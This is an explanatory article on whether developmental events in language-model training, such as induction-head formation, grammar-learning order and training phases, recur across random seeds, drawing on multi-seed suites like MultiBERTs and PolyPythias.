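# Reproducibility of developmental events across random seeds in language model training

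## What a random seed changes, and what counts as a developmental event

A language model is a program that predicts text. It acquires its abilities in training, when a second program gradually adjusts it to better predict a very large body of writing. Some choices in training are random, and a number called the random seed fixes most of them. Training the same model twice with the same code, texts and settings produces two different models unless the random choices also match. To study reproducibility across seeds, researchers compare such repeated runs to find which changes occur in every run, which occur at different points in training, and which occur in only some runs.

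Training a large model is expensive, so researchers often study a single released copy. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that a finding about one trained model may not hold for the procedure that produced it, meaning the model's design, its training data and the way its starting values are chosen. Testing whether it holds requires repeating the training. Because each repeat adds to the cost, most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than about 3 billion parameters, and it may not carry over to much larger ones.

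### Training, step by step

The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The calculation depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The loss measures how bad the predictions are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over many tokens. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and 3.91 if it gave 0.02.

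The training program takes the texts in batches. For each batch, it computes the loss, works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that loss, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each such update is called a step, and a complete training from the starting weights is called a run. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. For these models, each batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so one step covers 2,097,152 tokens, and a run takes 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens.

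A checkpoint is a copy of all the model's weights, saved at a given training step. Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints for each model: one before training began, ten at steps that doubled from 1 to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. A researcher can load any of these and test it as if training had stopped there.

Many of the changes that researchers look for involve attention heads. Current language models consist of layers, each containing several heads that work in parallel. As the model processes a token, each head draws information from certain earlier tokens, and this selection is called its attention pattern. The smallest model in Biderman and colleagues' table has 6 layers of 8 heads, 48 in all, and the largest has 1,440 heads. Each head's role emerges during training rather than being assigned by a programmer. One common role is that of the induction head. If A was followed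 by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the induction head draws information from the earlier B, and the model predicts B.

### What the seed fixes and what it leaves open

Computers usually produce random numbers with a formula that starts from a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence each time. Seeds that are close in value don't give similar sequences, so the sequence from seed 4 is no more like the one from seed 3 than the one from seed 900.

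The seed determines the initialization, which is the set of random starting values for the weights. Sellam and colleagues drew theirs from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the tails cut off. The seed also determines the data order, meaning which texts fall into which batch, and when. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) point out in *PolyPythias* that the Pythia code shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length, so each seed produces sequences that no other seed produces. Some recipes also include dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the model at each step, and the seed determines which parts.

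How much of this a seed controls depends on the program, and it is easy to get wrong. In the experiments of *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), on models that handle images and text, the seed set the initialization and dropout but not the shuffling. All three runs in each group therefore saw the same batches in the same order, so the reported spread between them left out the effect of data order, one of the main sources of difference. This mistake is common because a typical training program contains several random number generators. According to *Reproducibility* (2018), a guide in the documentation of the widely used software library PyTorch, the library's own generator, Python's and NumPy's may each need a seed. Some researchers use separate seeds on purpose. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) has one for the initialization and another for the data order, so that either can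 change alone.

Two runs with identical seeds can still diverge because of rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Graphics processors divide long sums among many cores, and in some operations each core adds its share as soon as it finishes, so the order can vary between runs. Thinking Machines explains that the calculation that turns a text into a prediction normally contains no such operations. The one commonly used exception is in the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to change the weights.

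Training can magnify these tiny rounding differences. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier twice, and the only difference between the runs was a change to one weight by the smallest amount the number format allows. After three passes through the data, the two copies differed in accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. By the end of training they were within 0.12 points, though their weights were different. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, confirmed that changing a single weight is enough to make runs diverge if the change comes early, and found that this sensitivity fades quickly as training goes on. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) cites work by Pham and colleagues in which hardware and software effects alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9%.

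Engineers can force the additions into a fixed order, though Summers and Dinneen report that this made the library they tested roughly 15% slower. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that when the order and every seed are fixed, repeated runs of an image classifier give the same network. PyTorch does not guarantee this across its versions or across types of machine. That matters a great deal for recreating a particular run, but less for comparing runs with different seeds, where rounding only adds one more source of variation.

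### Putting a date on a change

A developmental event is a change during training that a researcher can date by step or by number of tokens. For example, the model may begin to pass a test, or an attention head may begin to perform a particular function. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reserves the term "phase transition" for the rapid appearance of specialized attention patterns fairly early in training.

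Dating a developmental event requires a criterion for when it has occurred. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) counts a head as an induction head from the first checkpoint at which it gives the token an induction head should draw on more than 50 times the attention it gives to other tokens. A stricter threshold would give the same date or a later one.

The gap between checkpoints also limits how precisely an event can be dated. Van der Wal and colleagues associate the appearance of induction heads in the Pythia models with roughly step 1,000, but the only saved checkpoints in that region are steps 512 and 1,000. Two runs that formed their heads at steps 520 and 990 would get the same date. Wide gaps can also make a change look sudden. Xu reports a sharp transition in OLMo 1B, where the share of heads that fix on the first token of a text (attention sinks) rose from 7% to 70%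 between neighbouring checkpoints. Those checkpoints are at 117 billion and 264 billion tokens, so a steady climb over 100 billion tokens would have produced the same two measurements.

If the event is a new skill, what a pass means depends on the test. Suppose a model has trained only on sentences like "the dog barks". It might have learned to match the verb to the subject or to the nearest noun, and both rules give the right verb on these sentences. An in-distribution test, which resembles the training data, would use more sentences of the same sort, so its scores could not distinguish the two rules. An out-of-distribution test, which differs from the training data, could include "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Here the subject is plural and the noun nearest the verb is singular, so the rules give different verbs. Two runs can pass the in-distribution test at the same step and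 still choose different verbs for this sentence. Sellam and colleagues cite earlier work in which models of the same design, trained repeatedly, differed substantially on "stress tests" of this general kind.

### Ten runs and four questions

"Is this event reproducible?" can mean at least four things, which a hypothetical example helps distinguish. Suppose a team trains ten models with the same recipe but different seeds, each for 143,000 steps, this time on ordinary text with all kinds of sentences. The team tests each checkpoint on short subject-verb agreement ("the dog barks") and long agreement ("the keys to the cabinet are"), and dates each skill to the first checkpoint where accuracy reaches 90%. It then disables attention heads one at a time to find which ones long agreement depends on.

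| Run | Short agreement (step) | Long agreement (step) | Heads behind long agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 | one, in layer 4 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 5,000 | one, in layer 7 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 6,000 | two, in layers 3 and 6 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 8,000 | one, in layer 5 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 9,000 | two, in layers 4 and 5 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 11,000 | one, in layer 7 |
| 7 | 4,000 | 14,000 | one, in layer 6 |
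| 8 | 3,000 | 17,000 | two, in layers 5 and 8 |
| 9 | 5,000 | 20,000 | one, in layer 4 |
| 10 | 4,000 | not by step 143,000 | none |

Nine of the ten models acquire long agreement. Run 10 does not acquire it during the training shown in the table, but it might have with more training.

The models acquire the skill at different times, from step 3,000 to step 20,000. At step 10,000, five models have it and five don't, but four of those five acquire it later. Someone who looked only at step 10,000 might conclude that luck determines whether a model acquires the skill at all.

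Short agreement precedes long agreement in every run that acquires both. This order holds only within each run, since run 1 acquires long agreement before run 9 acquires short agreement. The finding would be trivial if the long test included the short sentences, because no model could then pass the long test first.

In *Language acquisition* (2023), 46 of 48 GPT-2 models trained from different seeds learned three grammatical skills in the same order, which is also the order found in children. Three skills allow six orders, so if every order were equally likely, about 8 of the 48 would have followed that one. The models improved at all three skills in parallel, so "order" here does not mean that a model finishes one skill before starting the next. In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) found a similar order even among models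 that differed in design and training data as well as in initialization.

*Do the same internal means produce it?* In the invented runs they do not, since six models rely on one head and three on a pair, in various layers. This question needs the most care of the four. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads in the same layer, along with all their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged. It therefore doesn't matter whether a head is number 3 in one run and number 7 in another, but it does matter whether a model relies on one head or two. Even so, all nine models might contain a head that draws on the subject when predicting the verb, and a researcher who asked only whether such a head exists would then answer yes.

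The mechanism behind a skill can also change after the skill forms. Xu followed three models, each with about a billion weights active at a time, and compared the induction heads present when the skill formed with those present at the end of training. Only 29% to 33% of the heads found at either point were present at both. Researchers comparing runs therefore have to specify the checkpoint as well as the skill, or they may mistake changes within each run for differences between runs.

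### Convergent and contingent outcomes

An outcome is convergent if nearly all runs of a training recipe reach it, and contingent if it depends on the seed. The terms come from evolutionary biology, where researchers have long debated whether the history of life would turn out the same way if it were replayed from the start. Outcomes can also fall between the two, and some outcomes for a skill can be more convergent than others. In the table, nine in ten runs have long agreement by the end of training, so that outcome is close to convergent, as is the order of the two skills. The date of long agreement and the number of heads behind it are contingent.

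Both words apply relative to a fixed recipe, which includes model size, data, settings and training length. If the team had stopped all ten runs at step 10,000, long agreement would have appeared in five of them instead of nine, even though each model learned in the same way. Changing the recipe in other ways may also shift an outcome along the scale, but showing this takes several runs of each recipe. Xu found that attention sinks spread gradually in Pythia 1B and abruptly in OLMo 1B, and attributed the difference to training data and model design. With only one run of each model, the difference could also come from the seed.

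## The model suites trained from many seeds

BERT is a language model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides of each gap. Thousands of papers report on its performance, most using a few released models. Sellam and colleagues call each released model an artifact, and the recipe that produced it a procedure. A researcher who writes that "BERT encodes grammar" is usually making a claim about the procedure, but has often tested only one artifact.

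Sellam and colleagues trained 25 more BERT models and compared them with the original. On most tests, the original's score fell within the range of the new ones. But it scored higher than all 25 at judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and it did worse than they did at answering questions about a passage. The original's scores alone would therefore overstate how well the training procedure does on the first of these tests and understate it on the second.

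Chance may not explain the whole gap, because the training recipe also changed slightly. The team could not get the exact texts used to train the original BERT, so it used a newer collection. It also trained on sequences of 512 tokens throughout, whereas the original used sequences of 128 tokens for 90% of its training. Researchers need runs that share everything except the seed to attribute a difference to it.

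### What each suite contains

Sellam and colleagues trained the MultiBERTs, 25 models with 12 layers each, on books and English Wikipedia for 2 million steps. Both the initialization and the data order differ between runs. The team released the final version of all 25 models but intermediate checkpoints for only five, so researchers can use only those five runs to study when something happens during training. The MultiBERTs also predict a masked token from the text on both sides of it, so findings about them may not hold for models that predict the next token from earlier text alone.

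Stanford CRFM (2021), a research centre at Stanford University, released ten next-token prediction runs under the name Mistral (no relation to the French company). Five runs trained GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, and five trained GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million. All ten used OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Each run has about 600 public checkpoints, and Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* explains how to download a single one, such as step 300,000 of a given run.

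PolyPythias is the largest of the public suites by number of runs. Van der Wal and colleagues added nine runs to the existing one at each of the five smallest Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of 50. All were trained on the Pile, a public collection of English documents. The team also released the shuffled order of the documents for each seed, so researchers can find which texts a model had just trained on when a skill appeared, and check whether another run trained on similar texts before the skill appeared there.

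Comparisons label the original run at each size "seed 0", although its seed was 1234, according to *pythia-410m-seed8*, a description published by EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia. The smallest models are also smaller than their names suggest. The table of sizes in EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M* lists only 1.2 million parameters for that model outside its embeddings (the tables of numbers that represent the vocabulary), compared with 302 million for the 410M model.

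Only one of the four suites has models with more than a billion parameters. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with the design of Meta's Llama-2-7B to measure how much test scores vary by chance. All ten runs used the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, so the models differ only in initialization. Van der Wal and colleagues reported in 2025 that the checkpoints were not public. Outside researchers therefore could not test these models for skills that Madaan and colleagues had not measured.

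| Suite | Design and size | Runs | Training text | Checkpoints per run | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | BERT-Base, 12 layers | 25 | Books and English Wikipedia | 28 for five runs; final model only for the other 20 | Yes |
| Mistral | GPT-2, 124M and 355M | 5 per size | OpenWebText | About 600 | Yes |
| PolyPythias | Pythia, 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M | 10 per size | The Pile | 154 | Yes |
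| Madaan and colleagues | Llama-2, 7B | 10 | Their own mixture | 21 | No |

### What the checkpoints can date

From step 1,000 onwards, the Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens. That gap is coarse early in training and fine later. The last 1,000 steps make up half of the training so far at step 2,000, but 1% at step 100,000.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, gave models prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible continuation is "Mary", but for a while early in training, Pythia models give the repeated name, "John", a higher probability. If the test allows only those two answers, accuracy falls below the 50% expected from guessing. In the original 160M model, the lowest measured accuracy was 31.7%, at step 2,000. The neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 1,000 and 3,000, so the true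 low point could lie almost anywhere between them.

Dahiya and Blondin therefore trained another 160M model and saved it every 50 steps through this stretch. Its accuracy was lowest at step 2,850. The first model might also have reached its lowest point after step 2,000, so the measurements don't establish that the second was 850 steps behind. Even if the timing differed, the seed need not be the reason. On the released model's page, *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* (2026), Dahiya and Blondin state that they trained the second model on a version of the Pile with duplicate documents removed. They report that its loss differed from that of an official Pythia model trained on the same version by 0.287 at step 1,000, and by no more than 0.056 from step 2,000 onwards.

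The coarser checkpoints are still enough to show whether the dip happens. Dahiya and Blondin found it in all nine of the 160M PolyPythias runs they examined. A researcher could date it more precisely using short runs with frequent checkpoints. The densely saved model stopped at step 10,000, so ten runs of that length would take 100,000 steps in total, fewer than the 143,000 of a single full Pythia run.

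For the MultiBERTs, the first intermediate checkpoint is at step 20,000. Each step covers 256 sequences of 512 tokens, so by then the model has trained on about 2.6 billion tokens. A Pythia model reaches its twelfth checkpoint, counting the one before training, in fewer tokens than that. Any skills a MultiBERTs model learned during this stretch are already present at the first measurement, so there is no way to tell which came first. Later checkpoints are 20,000 steps apart up to step 200,000, and 100,000 steps apart after that.

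The first checkpoint comes even later in the 7B runs, because Madaan and colleagues saved one every 10 billion tokens. Van der Wal and colleagues cite work by Tigges and colleagues in which several kinds of specialized attention head, including induction heads, appeared in Pythia models between about 2 billion and 10 billion tokens. If the 7B models developed on a similar schedule, most of this development would be over by their first checkpoint. Mistral is better suited to studying early events, because Stanford CRFM saved a checkpoint every 10 steps at the start of training.

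Events can also happen after a suite's runs have ended. On the standard form of MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects, the ten 7B models averaged 25.9% after 210 billion tokens, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Madaan and colleagues then trained a 13B model for longer on the same mixture of data, and its score jumped at around 800 billion tokens. This was a single run of a larger model, so it doesn't establish when the 7B models would improve, but it suggests that the ten runs may have ended well before the jump. If so, we can learn little from their agreement on MMLU about how reproducible the jump is. The PolyPythias runs, at 300 billion tokens, are not much longer.

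### Runs that vary one source of randomness

In the main PolyPythias runs, a new seed changes both the initialization and the data order, so either could be responsible when two runs differ. On their release page, van der Wal and colleagues list six more 160M runs, in addition to the 50 described above, that keep one of the two fixed. Three have the same initialization as the original 160M model but a different data order, and three have the same data order but a different initialization. Counting the original, each comparison has four runs.

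Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, used all six to check whether their results depended on either source. They studied which texts push a model's weights towards their final values at each stage of training. With the ordinary suite alone, they could have checked only whether their results held when both sources changed at once.

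All four runs in the data-order comparison start from one initialization. If those starting weights made the model unusually sensitive or insensitive to the order of its texts, every run in the group would be affected. More runs from the same initialization would not fix this weakness. Ruling it out would require several data orders for each of several initializations. The 7B runs have the matching limitation, as they combine ten initializations with a single data order. Among these four suites, researchers can isolate the effect of initialization at 160 million and 7 billion parameters, but the effect of data order only at 160 million.

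### A mix-up at the two smallest sizes

Repeated runs are informative only if they share a training recipe, and there is reason to doubt that they do for two of the PolyPythias sizes. The nine newer 14M runs used the standard Pile, but until 27 February 2026 the download address for the original Pythia 14M model held a version trained on the Pile with duplicates removed. EleutherAI has since moved that version to a separate address and replaced it with a model trained on the standard Pile.

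An unsigned note, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, reports the same problem at 31M. It also traces the published test results for the original run at 14M and 31M to the old files. If that is right, the published comparisons at both sizes are between one model trained on the deduplicated data and nine that were not.

Van der Wal and colleagues calculated inter-seed agreement (how often two models give the same answer, adjusted for chance) by comparing each new run with the original. At the two affected sizes, these figures would therefore mix the effect of the seed with the effect of the data. Comparisons among the nine new runs would still be sound, and the correction doesn't concern the three larger sizes. Anyone who downloaded the original 14M or 31M model before the change needs to check which version they have.

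### What repetition costs

Sellam and colleagues estimated that one MultiBERTs run took about 1,728 TPU-hours, or 4.5 days on 16 of Google's specialized chips. All 25 runs together took about 43,200 TPU-hours. They estimated emissions of about 250 kg of CO₂ equivalent per model, including the tests after training. A study of gender bias in the same paper required 50 more runs, and the estimate for the whole project was 12 tonnes, without subtracting anything for the use of clean energy.

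The computation in a training run grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a single 7B run on 210 billion tokens takes about as much computation as all 45 new PolyPythias runs combined. Madaan and colleagues trained ten such models. Van der Wal and colleagues say that limited computing resources kept them to models of at most 410 million parameters, and that they chose to use those resources for more seeds and more frequent checkpoints.

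Some larger open models come from collections that researchers built to compare training data. *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01*, from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets and models, provides reference runs on several well-known datasets. According to LAION, a related collection called DataDecide goes up to 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, so its largest models have more than twice the parameters of the largest PolyPythias but were trained on a third as much text. Researchers can see the effect of a seed in these collections only by comparing runs on the same dataset.

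## Training phases that recur from run to run

A phase is a stretch of training in which a model changes in a characteristic way, such as when its test scores first rise. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for phases in all fifty PolyPythias runs, using the models' answers to test questions, internal representations of text, and weights. In 48 of them, training followed broadly the same course as in other runs of the same model size. Other researchers have found similar regularities in models with different designs and training data.

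How closely the runs match depends on what is measured. Some changes occur at nearly the same step in every run, while others recur only in the same order. All the runs in a suite share a learning-rate schedule, which controls the size of the weight updates at each step, so some of the shared timing may come from that schedule.

### Answers to test questions

Van der Wal and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks, and on four of them models of every size did no better than guessing. The other four cover school science (ARC Easy and SciQ), everyday physical reasoning (Piqa) and predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA). Accuracy on these four begins to rise at around step 1,000. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000 it drops at every size except 410M, and the smallest models lose the most. Van der Wal and colleagues link this drop to earlier work on "saturation", a late decline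 in small models whose internal representations have too few dimensions for the predictions they need to make.

Two models with the same accuracy may still get different questions right. The team therefore also calculated inter-seed agreement, using a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and each answers yes to half of them. If their answers were unrelated, they would match on about 50 questions. If they match on 75, kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means the answers always match, and 0 means they match no more often than expected by chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each model answers yes. If both models answered yes to 90 of the 100 questions, unrelated answers would match on about 82, so 82 matches would give a kappa of 0.

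Van der Wal and colleagues found that kappa between the new runs and seed 0 peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by around step 10,000, and stayed there until the end of training. On a four-option test with evenly spread answers, this would mean that the share of questions with matching answers fell from about 78% to about 63%. The timing of the fall is approximate because the team's next tests after step 1,000 were at steps 3,000 and 13,000. The possible mix-up in seed 0's training data may also affect the figures for the 14M and 31M models.

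The runs agree most when they are barely better than guessing. Van der Wal and colleagues hypothesize that at this stage all the models choose the same wrong default answer. ARC Easy is scored by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the text of each option, so a model that had learned little except which words are common might favour options made of common words. Since the positions of these options would vary from question to question, two such models would often match and have a high kappa even if neither knew any science. The default can't be a fixed position, such as always choosing the first option, because those matches would count as chance agreement under kappa.

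The team also compared each run's earlier answers with its own final answers. This self-consistency reached a kappa of about 0.5 by step 1,000, stayed level until step 10,000, and then rose until the end of training. At step 10,000, a model's answers agreed with its own final answers about as closely as with those of a model from another seed at the same step.

In some phases, models acquire undesirable habits as well as skills. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models began to learn gender agreement, such as matching "herself" to a female subject. At about the same time, they shifted abruptly towards male words when completing simple sentences about people. The bias scores varied widely between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences between the models.

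### Information in the internal representations

For each token, every layer of a model produces a list of numbers called a representation. Researchers can test what information it contains by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the representation. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes on seven tasks: parts of speech, grammatical relations between words, names of people and places, phrases that refer to the same thing, categories of word meaning, sentiment, and topic. Each probe received a weighted average of the representations from all layers and learned the weighting along with the task.

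Macro-F1 measured how well the probe predicted the labels. Each label's F1 score combines the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores over all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

A good score alone would be weak evidence, because a probe can learn to predict labels even from an untrained model's representations. The team therefore also calculated a codelength, the amount of information needed to describe the probe and correct its mistakes, and divided it by the codelength for the untrained model. A codelength ratio near 0 means that training has made the property much easier to extract.

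The last measure, the subspace angle, compares the probes from two consecutive checkpoints. It is near 0° if both probes use the same directions in the representation, and 90° if the directions are entirely different. A large angle means the model has reorganized the relevant information between the two checkpoints.

Macro-F1 and the codelength ratio began to improve near step 1,000 and were mostly close to their final values by step 10,000, though macro-F1 kept changing in the smaller models. The subspace angle rose until about step 1,000, stayed high until about step 10,000, and fell to around 20° by the end of training. These curves differed little between seeds.

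They were also similar across model sizes. For each measure, the team joined the values for all tasks and checkpoints into one series per size and correlated the series. The average correlations were 0.99 for macro-F1, 0.98 for the codelength ratio and 0.94 for the subspace angle. High values are expected, since any two curves that start low, climb and level off will correlate strongly, and a task that is hard for one size tends to be hard for the others. The correlations therefore support a shared overall course but don't show that the changes happen at the same steps.

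From these results, van der Wal and colleagues distinguish an "initial learning phase" between steps 1,000 and 10,000 from a "critical learning phase" between steps 10,000 and 100,000. These boundaries are rough, and the paper is inconsistent about the two phases, placing most improvements in the critical phase but most learning in the initial one.

### Dividing a run into states

A training map divides a run into phases using only the model's weights. Van der Wal and colleagues reduced each checkpoint to 14 statistics, such as the average size of the weights, how much they vary, and how many are close to zero. They put the statistics on a common scale and fitted a hidden Markov model to the resulting sequences.

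A hidden Markov model assumes that a process is always in one of a few states that can't be observed directly. Each state tends to produce certain measurements and has some probability of leading to any other state. The fitting procedure searches for the states and probabilities that best account for the measurements. The team used five states, numbered 0 to 4, because five was close to the best number on a standard statistical criterion at every size. The team then used the fitted model to assign each checkpoint to a state, and the sequence of states is the training map.

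In 48 of the 50 runs, the model passed through the states in order without returning to an earlier one. The table gives the average step of each transition and its spread across seeds. The figures for 410M leave out the two exceptions.

| Size | State 0 to 1 | State 1 to 2 | State 2 to 3 | State 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
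| 31M | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

The accompanying text puts the second and third transitions between steps 1,000 and 10,000, which these figures contradict.

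At the four smaller sizes, the timing of the transitions varies little between runs. All the 160M runs left state 0 at the same checkpoint, and no spread at these sizes exceeds 3,500 steps. At 410M, the first three transitions each have a spread of more than 20,000 steps, even without the outliers. The spread of the first transition is larger than its average step, and no transition can happen before step 0, so a minority of the runs must have left state 0 much later than the rest. The consistency at the smaller sizes may therefore not extend to larger ones.

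The states also may not correspond to real phases. If the weights drifted steadily, a model with five states would still divide the drift into five pieces, and it would divide similar runs in similar places. The 14M transitions look rather like this, since the final four states each last between 33,000 and 36,000 steps. The maps are good evidence that the weights follow similar paths, but weaker evidence that anything in particular happens at the boundaries.

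### The two outlier runs

The exceptions are the 410M runs with seeds 3 and 4. Van der Wal and colleagues first identified them as outliers because their final accuracy on the four informative benchmarks was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. No other run met this criterion. Both runs also had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss, and the team saw none in the other runs.

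Their training maps also differ from the rest. Both runs entered state 2 early, jumped from there to state 4 without ever reaching state 3, and later fell back to state 0, a return that the team calls a fork. The jump to state 4 came with more variation in the singular values of the weights, which describe how strongly a layer amplifies different inputs. That variation then fell sharply, and accuracy dropped with it.

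The maps showed the departure from the usual path long before the scores fell, so a map might give early warning of a bad run. To test this, the team counted how many checkpoints each run spent in each state and used the counts to predict its final score. For the 410M runs, the predictions accounted for 99% of the variation between runs (an R² of 0.99). They were almost as good when the states came from a hidden Markov model fitted to the 31M, 70M or 160M runs (0.96 or 0.97), but poor when the model was fitted to the 14M runs (0.18).

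These results are less impressive than they look. With only ten runs and five counts, random scores would give an R² of about 0.4 on average. Seed 4 is also an outlier, with a listed value of −2.80, compared with −0.57 for seed 3 and between 0.29 and 0.49 for the other eight. The paper calls these values regression coefficients, but there is one for each run and they sum to zero, so they are probably predicted scores. If so, a regression that only singled out seed 4 would have an R² of about 0.9.

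The method also saves little computation. Van der Wal and colleagues found that they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, or 84% of the run, to make a reliable prediction.

Nishida and colleagues studied which texts move a model's weights towards their final values. Among these texts, literature was relatively prominent early in training, and science and technology later. This shift recurred in the 160M and 410M runs they examined, except for the 410M run with seed 3, one of the outliers noted above.

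Two outliers in fifty runs are too few to establish how often training goes wrong. Both occurred at the largest model size, which would happen about 4% of the time if outliers were equally likely at every size. This weakly suggests that larger models are more prone to them.

### From common words to longer contexts

The recurring phases also appear outside the Pythia recipe. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, each with its own initialization and data order. They saved 222 checkpoints per run and recorded how well each one predicted a million tokens not used in training.

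At step 100, "the", commas and full stops made up 99.8% of the models' output. By step 1,000, the models were repeating short, common phrases, and 86.5% of their completions contained "of the first". By step 10,000, they generally produced coherent sentences.

The team compared these stages with n-gram models, which predict a token from a fixed number of preceding tokens. A unigram model uses only how common each token is, a bigram model uses the one preceding token, and a 5-gram model uses the preceding four. The GPT-2 models' predictions came closest to the unigram model's at around step 1,000, then to those of the bigram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models in turn. The runs were most alike at the unigram stage, which would be expected if the shared default answer in the PolyPythias runs came from word frequency. Their predictions then diverged somewhat.

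Individual tokens also had similar learning curves in different runs. For a typical token, the curve from a second run was closer to its curve from the first run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. Word frequency must explain part of this similarity, because every model learns common tokens more easily than rare ones, and frequency alone accounted for 76% of the variation in when the models learned a token.

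The models often became worse at predicting a particular token partway through training, sometimes suddenly. Chang and colleagues measured the total size of these setbacks for each token and found a correlation of 0.79 between runs, although a token's frequency accounted for only 8% of the variation. Each run used the same text in a different order, so the texts a model had just trained on can't explain why the same tokens were affected in every run. They conclude that some changes become possible only once the model has reached a certain state, and that some abilities therefore depend on earlier ones.

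Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, had already found the move from unigram to bigram predictions in BERT, GPT-2 and LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, extended the comparison to 1,418 checkpoints, including those of the PolyPythias and Mistral models, single runs of larger Pythia models up to 12 billion parameters, and 18 small models of their own. The small models were six seeds each of Pythia's transformer design and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV.

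At each checkpoint, they estimated how far a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words each accounted for the probability the model gave it. They found the same three phases in every model:

1. The influence of word frequency rises sharply, and similarity in meaning begins to matter.
2. The influence of frequency falls, while that of the 5-gram probability rises.
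3. Both change more slowly and begin to level off.

When the influence of frequency peaked, these three properties together explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the 18 small models correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher at each step tested, even between models of different designs. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may itself be the main cause of the phases.

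The evidence is more limited for some of these models. The Mamba and RWKV models had at most 169 million parameters and trained on only about 2 billion tokens. The Pythia models with a billion or more parameters have one run each, so they show that the phases appear at larger sizes but not how much the timing varies between seeds.

Some of these otherwise similar runs also had brief deviations. Michaelov and colleagues found that one 345M GPT-2 model's predictions departed from the pattern at a single checkpoint, step 256,000. One of Chang and colleagues' five models had a small, temporary rise in loss around step 500,000, which briefly made it less like the others.

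### The order in which runs learn grammar

*Language acquisition* tested its 48 GPT-2 models on many more skills than the three it compared with children's. Every 100 steps, each model was tested on 96 sets of sentence pairs, with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence in each pair. A model passed a pair if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. By the end of training, all the models were above chance on 64 of the 96 tests.

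For each model, the researchers ranked these 64 by when the model reached 90% of its final accuracy on each. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.743, where 1 would mean an identical order. When the researchers shuffled the rankings 1,000 times, they never got a correlation that high.

The criterion may have inflated this figure. If a model's final accuracy on a test is barely above chance, 90% of that accuracy is below chance, so the model can cross the threshold early through noise. This would happen on the same weak tests in every run, so the order would look reproducible even where the models learned little. The researchers themselves suspect the criterion, because simple subject-verb agreement was among the last things the models learned and a long-distance question structure was among the first.

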